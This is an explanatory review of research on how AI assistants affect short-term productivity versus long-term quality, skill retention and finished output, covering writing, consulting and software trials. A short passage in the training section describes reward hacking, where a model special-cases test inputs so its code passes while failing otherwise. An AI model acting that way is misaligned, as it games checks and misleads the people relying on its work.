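# Short-Term Productivity and Long-Term Quality in AI-Assisted Work

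## What does it mean for assisted work to look good now and turn out worse later?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that drafts text, writes code or analyses data on request. Most researchers who study how such tools affect the speed and quality of people's work measure early, by timing the task or having someone grade a report on the day its author finishes it. Other consequences appear later, when a client finds a wrong figure in the report, a programmer has to change code that nobody on the team understands, or the author has to write the next report while the assistant is down. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, describes the evidence as mostly covering individual performance over minutes to weeks.

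Workers with AI assistance can do better than unassisted workers when measured early, but worse when measured later. The later problems can be in the product, such as errors and awkward code, or in the worker, whose skills may have weakened or never formed.

### Three outcomes

Assisted performance is how fast and how well a person does a task while the AI tool is available. Quality here means only what a grader can judge at that moment. A researcher can measure assisted performance in an afternoon.

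Downstream quality means the errors, rework and upkeep that appear after a worker hands the work on. The evidence is usually in other people's records, such as bug reports or the hours a colleague spends on repairs, so researchers have to follow each piece of work after it leaves its author.

Unassisted skill is how well the same person does such a task with the tool removed. When researchers test it again after a delay, they measure skill retention. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes Y for the immediate output and K for unassisted capability, so that the change in skill over a period of AI use is

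ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is the score before the period and K₁ the score after it. Without K₀, or a comparison group that started level, a poor K₁ might only mean that the person was weak to begin with. The usage logs of AI companies contain millions of examples of Y and, as Fan points out, no record of K.

These outcomes can change independently. A consultant might hand over clean reports for years with an assistant's help and lose the ability to write one alone. A programmer might keep every skill and still leave behind code that adds weeks to colleagues' work. The outcomes can also affect one another, because checking an assistant's draft takes skill. Riva and colleagues include error detection among the abilities to test in a person, and give the example of spotting a mistake without prompting from an AI. If that ability fades, errors could increase later even if the tool has not changed.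 How much a lost skill matters depends on the job and on what happens when the tool fails.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists studied this problem in skill learning long before AI assistants existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that can be measured during practice or right after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention (being able to do the thing after a gap) and transfer (being able to do it in a new setting). A teacher cannot observe learning directly and has to infer it from a later test. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* explains that a few hours or days of rest before the test let the temporary effects of practice wear off, so that what remains is more likely to be learning.

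People can learn without any visible improvement, and they can improve during practice without learning much. A 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan shows the second case. Participants practised three arm movements, with 18 trials of each. Each movement meant knocking down three of six small barriers in a set order. One group finished all its trials of one movement before starting the next, which psychologists call blocked practice. The other group practised the movements in random order. The blocked group was faster during practice. Ten days later the random group was ahead, and when the test was in random order, the blocked group appeared to have learned almost nothing. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, observe that if the researchers had stopped at the end of training, blocked practice would have seemed the better method.

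The Bjorks explain such reversals by distinguishing retrieval strength, which is how easily a memory comes to mind at present, from storage strength, which is how well it connects with the rest of what a person knows. In their theory, performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, write that the higher retrieval strength already is, the less storage strength further practice adds. Practice that keeps the answer easy to retrieve therefore goes smoothly but produces little lasting learning. Some forgetting between attempts makes the next attempt harder but more useful.

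Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that slow a learner down during practice but improve retention and transfer. Examples are spacing study sessions, mixing topics, varying practice conditions, and answering questions from memory instead of rereading. A related finding, the generation effect, is that people benefit more in the long run from producing an answer themselves than from being shown it.

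That finding bears on tools that supply answers, and *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between performance and learning to them directly. Fan argues that effort is part of how skill forms, so an assistant that takes over the effortful steps by default would also take away opportunities to learn. This is a prediction about a mechanism, and it has an exception, because a difficulty helps only a learner with enough background to overcome it. The Bjorks stress that many difficulties are simply undesirable. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues from the limits of working memory that an added difficulty may do no good when a learner must hold many parts of the material in mind together. An assistant that ends a hopeless struggle may therefore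 do the learner no harm, and may help.

Learners are poor judges of which situation they are in. In an experiment that the Bjorks describe, people who practised keystroke patterns one at a time in blocks did much worse on the next day's test than they expected, while those who mixed the patterns predicted their scores quite closely. A worker's feeling of having learned a lot from an assistant is therefore weak evidence of skill.

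### Technical debt

Software engineers call a burden that a product carries forward "technical debt". *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) quotes the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping a first version of code to "going into debt". Cunningham thought a little debt was useful because it speeds development, provided the team promptly repays it with a rewrite.

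*Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016), the report of a 2016 research seminar, defines technical debt as design or implementation choices that are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes costlier or impossible. In the report's terms, the principal is what the team saved by taking such a shortcut, or what a proper solution would cost now. The interest is the extra cost that builds up while the shortcut stays in place, through slower work, new defects, and further code that depends on the flawed part.

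Suppose a programmer needs the same tax calculation on five screens and pastes it five times, which saves an afternoon over writing a single shared version. In terms of technical debt, that afternoon is the principal. When the code ships, all five screens work and a tester finds nothing wrong. But each time the tax rate changes, someone has to find and edit all five copies, and if they miss one, the program charges some customers the wrong amount.

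The seminar's definition limits technical debt to a system's internal condition, above all how easily people can maintain and extend it. A wrong figure that reaches a customer is an error and not in itself debt, but downstream quality covers both. As Wiese notes, debt creates no extra work if nobody will ever change the code, so shortcuts in a throwaway script are sensible.

Avgeriou and colleagues report that developers often take on debt without knowing it and discover it during maintenance. They add that, in the examples collected from industry, the most significant debt came from design trade-offs, which measurements of code quality do not detect. Code that passes an automatic checker at hand-over may therefore still carry significant debt. Managers may not see the debt either. In Wiese's account, they know about the deadline pressure that came before it and the missed deadlines that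 come after, but cannot connect the two.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an office writes 100 reports with an AI assistant, and each takes 20 minutes less than it used to. That saves 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours. But the share of reports with a serious error rises from 4% to 8%, which means four extra errors, and each takes 6 hours to fix some weeks later. Fixing the extra errors takes 24 hours, so the office saves 9.3 hours overall.

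If each error costs 10 hours, the four extra errors cost 40, and the office loses 6.7 hours. The gain disappears when an error costs about 8.3 hours. In general, for n reports, a saving of s hours per report, a rise of d in the error rate and a cost of c hours per error,

net gain = n × (s − d × c)

and the break-even cost is s ÷ d, here one third of an hour divided by 0.04. The number of reports drops out, so writing more of them only enlarges whichever result the office already has.

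| Cost of each error | Saved at hand-over | Cost of four extra errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 33.3 hours | 24 hours | gain of 9.3 hours |
| about 8.3 hours | 33.3 hours | 33.3 hours | zero |
| 10 hours | 33.3 hours | 40 hours | loss of 6.7 hours |

A researcher who stops measuring at hand-over records 33.3 hours in every row. The person who wrote the reports may well record the same figure if someone in another department does the repairs.

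Even for a researcher who waits for errors to appear, they are harder to measure than time saved. Every report contributes to the estimate of time saved, but only a handful contain a serious error. If someone compared 100 assisted reports with 100 unassisted ones and the tool had no effect on errors, the number of reports with serious errors would still differ by four or more in roughly three comparisons out of ten, by chance alone. A study can therefore be large enough to establish the time saved but far too small to measure the tool's effect on serious errors.

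Long-run results can also be better than early ones. Suppose the writers learn from the assistant's drafts and corrections, and after some months their error rate falls to 3%. The office then has one fewer error than before the tool, and at 6 hours an error its total gain is 39.3 hours, more than the hand-over figure. The writers may keep some of that improvement when they work alone. Riva and colleagues include this route, which they call scaffolding and feedback, among the ways AI use could build human capability. A measurement in the first week can miss this improvement, and people may still be learning to use the tool then.

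### How researchers isolate the effect of the tool

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI tool. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in talent, motivation and everything else that affects the work, so a clear difference between them afterwards is probably due to the tool. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned, and participants who are given the tool still choose how to use it. If those who asked for explanations later outscore those who asked for finished answers, the reason may be that keener learners ask for explanations. Fan therefore distinguishes the assigned condition from the actual division of mental work.

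Often a firm has already rolled out the tool, so researchers can't randomly assign who uses it. They can instead use a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in adopters with the change over the same time in non-adopters. If adopters go from 10 finished tasks a week to 14, and non-adopters from 9 to 11, the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 tasks a week. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups. The best-known example is from outside AI. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey before and after the state raised its minimum wage in April 1992, with neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. The method assumes parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) states as the two groups following parallel paths had there been no treatment. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) remarks that researchers rarely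 validate this assumption. It could fail for AI tools because the teams that adopt early may be the ones that were already speeding up.

Studies report results in different units, such as minutes, exam points or graders' marks. To compare them, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a group's scores spread. If exam scores have an SD of 10 points and the tool raises the average by 3, the effect is 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average person to about the 62nd percentile of the group without the tool. The same 3 points would be 0.6 SD in a group whose scores spread half as widely, so a larger effect in SD doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in anyone's work.

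### How developers train an assistant

The timing of measurement matters to the companies that build assistants as well as to those who study them. Developers train a model using a training signal, which is information about which of its outputs were good, such as a person's rating of an answer or a program's report that a piece of code passed its tests. In reinforcement learning, the developer's system scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that arrives within seconds cannot account for an error that a client finds three months later, unless it happens to predict such errors. An early measurement used in place of a later one is called a surrogate outcome.

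Reward hacking is raising the score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, a model scored on passing tests might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers but fails on everything else. Work can also turn out worse later without any reward hacking, because code that passes every test in the way the model's developers intended can still be hard to change a year later.

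## How large are the gains when assisted work is measured at once?

Trials of AI-assisted work became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers usually time a task, have independent evaluators grade the result, or do both. Most randomised trials use simple tasks, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), and the gains on simple tasks are often large. On harder work, the results range from clear gains to clear losses. In one well-known trial, participants took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

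Researchers report these gains as either time saved per task or added output per hour, and the two figures are easy to confuse. If a task takes 40% less time, a worker can do 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many per hour, so "40% less time" and "67% more output" describe the same change. If a task takes 19% longer, the worker does about 16% fewer per hour.

### Writing

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the weaker workers gained most. People who had tried ChatGPT in the trial were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their jobs two weeks later, and 1.6 times as likely after two months. The follow-up did not assess their later work.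 Noy told MIT News that the time savings might be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write the prompts.

In later trials, writers with AI have reliably worked faster, but *AI and jobs* describes the effect on quality as mixed. Skilled creative workers who let the AI do most of the writing sometimes produced worse text, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft. The review attributes much of the benefit to weaker writers to "passive pasting", which means handing in the AI's text with little or no change. If weak and strong writers both do this, the grader is comparing two texts by the same model, so the gap between the writers closes without either having written better. This fits a randomised experiment in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), where AI narrowed the gap between people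 with more and less education but the underlying differences in skill remained.

Savings on a single task are also a poor guide to savings over a working week. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 6,000 workers at many firms for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 25%. Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week. The average saving among everyone who had access, including people who didn't use the tool, was 1.4 hours. The tool mainly affected work that people could change on their own, and had little effect on work they had to coordinate with others.

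### Analysis and consulting

The best-known experiment on analytical work dates from 2023, though its journal version appeared in 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and tested GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline, then was randomly assigned to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

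About half of the consultants (385) did 18 tasks for developing a new product. The researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders gave the unassisted group an average mark of 4.38, compared with 5.68 for the group with GPT-4 and 5.86 for the group that also had the introduction. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute puts the overall improvement in quality at about 32%.

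The other 373 participants had to solve a business problem using a company's figures and interviews with its customers and staff. The researchers had picked this task because GPT-4 did it badly, even though it looked like ordinary consulting work.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
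| GPT-4 with introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Across the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They were also faster, and their answers scored higher for coherence, so a client who judged by coherence would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often. Of the consultants with GPT-4, 60% of those given an introduction to prompting were right, compared with 71% of those who weren't. The introduction may have reduced accuracy, but with about 120 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

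We can apply the break-even formula from the earlier example of the office reports to these figures. On the business problem, GPT-4 saved about 9.2 minutes per consultant and raised the share of wrong answers by about 0.186, and 9.2 ÷ 0.186 is roughly 49 minutes. If wrong recommendations take longer than that to fix on average, the tool loses more time than it saves. Lijo (2026) calls this threshold the break-even defect cost in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of research on time saved by AI. A wrong recommendation to a real client would probably take much longer to fix.

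Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose this task deliberately, so their result doesn't show how common such tasks are, and newer models may well solve it. The more lasting problem is that the consultants had no obvious way to know which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. The researchers call the boundary between tasks the model handles well and tasks it gets wrong a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side.

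*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with newer models in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked either without AI or with one of 13 models. Expert graders marked the assisted work 0.6 points higher, a rise of 18% or 0.34 SD. Earnings per minute rose from $0.69 to $1.24 with AI. These earnings reflect both speed and quality, because the researchers paid $15 for each task that earned at least 2 out of 7, with a possible bonus of another $15. But the earnings figure covers only tasks that reached the minimum grade, and the quality figure leaves out work that graders marked zero, so neither measures whether AI made outright failures more or less common.

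The comparison between the two consulting experiments also depends heavily on the units. GPT-4 alone raised marks by about 30% in the 2023 experiment, compared with a gain of 18% in the other. In standard deviations, the gains were 2.9 and 0.34, because the unassisted consultants in 2023 had very similar marks, with an SD of just 0.45. The 2023 gain was larger, but the eightfold difference in standard deviations overstates how much more it would matter to a client.

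### Finding information

Using AI for research can make the work feel easier without improving the result. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), 40 pairs of participants each did four research tasks using two AI systems, a conversational search plugin, and ordinary Google Search. They found the work less demanding with AI and felt that they worked better as a team, but their reports were not necessarily better. In one part of the comparison, reports assembled from copied web pages were better than those built on copied AI answers, because the pages gave participants richer material to select from. A direct answer saves reading, but the reader may miss material that belonged in the report. Waiting for the AI and answering its clarifying questions could also use up the time it saved.

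### Early trials of coding tools

In 2023, Peng and colleagues published a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished in 56% less time than those without it.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubt that this figure carries over to ordinary programming. In the trial that produced it, participants could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and the task needed no knowledge of an existing program. The model's training data had probably also included many similar servers. Paradis and colleagues measured a 21% saving in another trial with an artificial task.

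Studies of programmers doing their own work have found increases of 14% to 51% in output, but they measure output by counting things such as lines of code or pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code for the same function, or programmers may split the same work into smaller pieces. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programming productivity, of which nine measured time, four counted commits (saved sets of changes) and one counted lines. It stresses how much the studies' designs differ, which makes any single average hard to interpret.

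The time saved also depends on how people use the tool. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), programmers who used only Copilot's in-code suggestions or only its chat window finished sooner than those without Copilot. Those who used both took about as long as those without it, and very frequent chatting could cancel the saving.

### METR's 2025 trial

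Becker and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI systems can do. They studied whether AI helps experienced programmers with work they would be doing anyway. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept outside contributions. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average.

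Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by cutting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

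The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their own time, including any changes a reviewer requested before the project accepted the code. The recorded time therefore included repairs to poor code, which a trial that stopped timing at the first finished version would have left out. The projects also had strict standards, so the accepted code rarely contained mistakes.

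Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The researchers examined 20 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other programmers or to later models.

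Lijo re-analysed METR's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. Suppose, for example, that AI turns a 1-hour task into 1.5 hours and a 10-hour task into 8. The average of the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.8, is 1.15, a 15% slowdown, but total time falls from 11 hours to 9.5, a 14% saving. Lijo's estimates for METR's data all show a slowdown. It is 19% or 24% depending on the averaging method, and 34% without a correction for tasks happening to be harder in one condition.

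The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Each developer did each task only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo calculates from the data that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### METR's follow-up and later evidence

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects together worked on more than 800 tasks.

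With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data alone do not rule out that AI had no effect on either group.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true time saved. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without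 AI.

The measured task times had also become less reliable. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not easily say how long one task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the conditions, so comparing times no longer meant comparing the same work.

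METR concluded that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence for how much more. That conclusion relies on conversations with the participants, and the first trial had shown that participants' estimates of their own speed were unreliable. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI. This supports METR's concern about missing tasks, since developers presumably expected even larger benefits on the tasks they withheld.

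In November 2026 METR researchers tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, nobody could hold back the work best suited to AI. But the pilot only compared the two models, so it cannot show how much time either saves over working without AI.

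Thomas Kwa, also at METR, tried to infer the gain from the amount of code Anthropic produces. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and does as much as it used to, an assumption Becker and colleagues had warned about. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Even real gains in coding may shrink before they reach a firm's products, as Chen and Stratton (2026) found across 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*.

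### Errors on the day

The consultants' wrong answers show that researchers can see some errors at once if they look for them. *Generative AI at Work* reports that the most skilled customer support agents became slightly faster and slightly worse with AI assistance. In the experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), participants looked for flaws in written software requirements, with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made no significant difference to how long they took, and the researchers conclude that its effect on the inspection was negative.

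Headline figures often leave out the time spent checking for errors. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, its test of AI models on professional tasks, described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than human experts. When the GDPval paper includes the time an expert spends reviewing each output and redoing the ones that fail, the speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were correct.

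Lijo also works out how long a sensible worker should check. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and that finding an error which is there takes κ minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute. After V minutes of checking, the probability that an error is still in the draft is

q × e^(−V/κ)

An error costs R minutes to repair now or c minutes if it gets out, so finding it saves c − R. One more minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q × e^(−V/κ) ÷ κ. It is worth spending that minute as long as this probability, multiplied by c − R, is more than one minute. The worker should therefore stop when

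q × e^(−V/κ) = κ ÷ (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error, and the right side does not contain q. So as long as checking is worthwhile, a better AI model saves checking time but does not reduce the errors that get through. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the share is about 0.85% for both a model that errs in 10% of drafts and one that errs in 2%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes with the first model and about 4 minutes with the second.

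A worker who trusts the AI too much can lose time overall. Suppose the model errs in 10% of drafts but the worker believes the rate is 1%. They spend less than a minute checking each draft and finish nearly 12 minutes sooner, but about 8.5% of their work goes out with an error. Once the time spent dealing with those errors is included, the average loss is 33.5 minutes per task.

The consultants' results on the business problem fit this pattern, but Lijo points out that a worker who judged the model accurately would also check little if mistakes had few consequences, as may be true in an experiment. To test the idea, Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures. When the reviewer's instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and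 let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Since the reviewer was a model, this is only indirect evidence about people.

### Felt speed and measured speed

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such tools, observes that surveys are the most common source of evidence on developers' productivity. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with them. Its developers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, an error of about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work and had recorded their own hours. One possible explanation is that people judge time partly by effort. The pairs of searchers also found AI-assisted work less demanding, but their reports were not clearly better.

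Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The speedup from AI can be larger than the gain in value, even when people report the speedup accurately, because AI changes which tasks they take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speedup, but without AI the researcher might never have built the chart, and the project might have been almost as good. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group, argues that estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand give an upper limit on the time saved,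 because without AI engineers would have built less or built it differently.

Some answers in METR's survey were probably also too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may also have overcorrected, or done different work. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

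There is no reliable way to correct for this overestimation. METR knows of only one study that has measured both felt and actual time savings in the same people, its own trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools. People who now work with agents all day may judge their speed more accurately than those developers did, or less accurately, because several jobs running at once are harder to time.

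## How much of the gain reaches finished and usable work?

Several people usually handle a program or a report before anyone can use it. In software, a programmer saves changes as commits and groups them into a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the project. The team then tests the merged code and releases it to users.

Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step of production that shows up in finished output. If AI raises the amount of code by 30% and the number of finished features by 6%, pass-through is 20%. The largest studies of software firms and developers find that most of the gain in code does not reach finished output.

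### From code to finished features

Chen and Stratton followed work at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design to compare adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They think the parallel trends assumption is plausible because firms took different amounts of time over security checks, legal approval and small trials, and these differences probably had little to do with how fast the firms were growing.

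They estimated separate effects for AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and for coding agents, which plan, edit and test code over many steps with little human input.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Issues resolved | no significant change | no significant change |

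Issues are the tasks that a team lists in a tracking program such as Jira, and a team resolves one only when its code is in use. With agents, teams resolved slightly more issues, but the increase could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. If the other estimates are correct, at most 40% of the gain in lines of code and about half of the gain in pull requests reached finished work. The number of whole projects, which Jira calls epics, did not rise significantly either.

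Teams do not seem to have used the gain to take on bigger issues instead of more of them. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. There is also no clear evidence that firms used the gain to employ fewer people. The estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but those for engineers are less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

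Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The software company Assembled reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that its median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026, as pull requests became more numerous and grew to about 2.5 times their earlier size.

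Review may not be the whole explanation. Writing about an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers might use the time they save to test code or reduce technical debt, and that cautious managers might use AI mainly for minor bugs. Such work can be valuable without adding features, so firms may have benefited in ways that a count of issues doesn't measure.

### Why speeding up one step adds less to the total

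Suppose a feature takes ten working days: two to plan, four to code, two to review, and two to test and release. If AI halves the coding time, the total falls to eight days, so the team finishes only 25% more features in the same time. If coding took no time, the other work would still take six days, and output would rise by 67%. If AI halves the coding time but writes longer code that adds a day of review, the total is nine days and the gain is 11%.

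The gain can be even smaller when different people write and review the code. Suppose a team writes 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 11. With AI the team writes 13, a rise of 30%, but the reviewers still handle only 11. Finished work rises by 10%, and the backlog of unreviewed pull requests grows by two a week. If each review also takes 10% longer, the reviewers can handle only 10 a week, and finished work does not rise. The team could recover some of the gain by having programmers write less and review more.

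### From commits to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage separately for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI at the time of the study might have been using it privately.

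The headline figures are rises of 180% in commits, 50% in the number of projects developers worked on, and 30% in releases. These figures add up separate estimates for three generations of tools, so no single group of developers increased its commits by 180%. The estimates for commits are 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside the developer, and 34% for agents that work on their own.

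Part of the difference between commits and releases arises because Demirer and colleagues counted no contribution to releases from agents that work on their own, since those agents could not publish one. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 145%, far more than the 30% rise in releases.

The gain shrinks most between lines of code and pull requests. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65% and releases by 20%. The percentage increase in releases was therefore under 3% of the increase in lines of code and about 31% of the increase in pull requests. The rise in lines of code may partly reflect wordier code.

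Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor of A and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output it receives, relative to the effort people add. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output and human effort can replace each other. When σ is below 1, extra code is of limited use without extra human effort.

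The best-fitting values for autocomplete are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A = 3.28. The formula gives G ≈ 1.54, or 54% more files changed. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 30% more commits, and repeating this step gives the remaining predictions.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents working alongside the developer, measured |
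|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because human effort at the later stages stays the same. Agents did better than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The simplified model uses the same θ and σ at every stage and assumes people cannot move time from writing code to reviewing it, and Demirer and colleagues treat its results as suggestive.

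Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains than Chen and Stratton, partly because the two teams averaged differently. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who seldom used the tools. Demirer and colleagues averaged each adopter's percentage change, which gives a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time programmer. In an example from their paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by about 11%. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter and 217% among the least active quarter.

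The estimate for releases is also less certain than the one for commits. It covers only the small minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. It varies by product, from 29% for developers who adopted Claude Code to almost nothing for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

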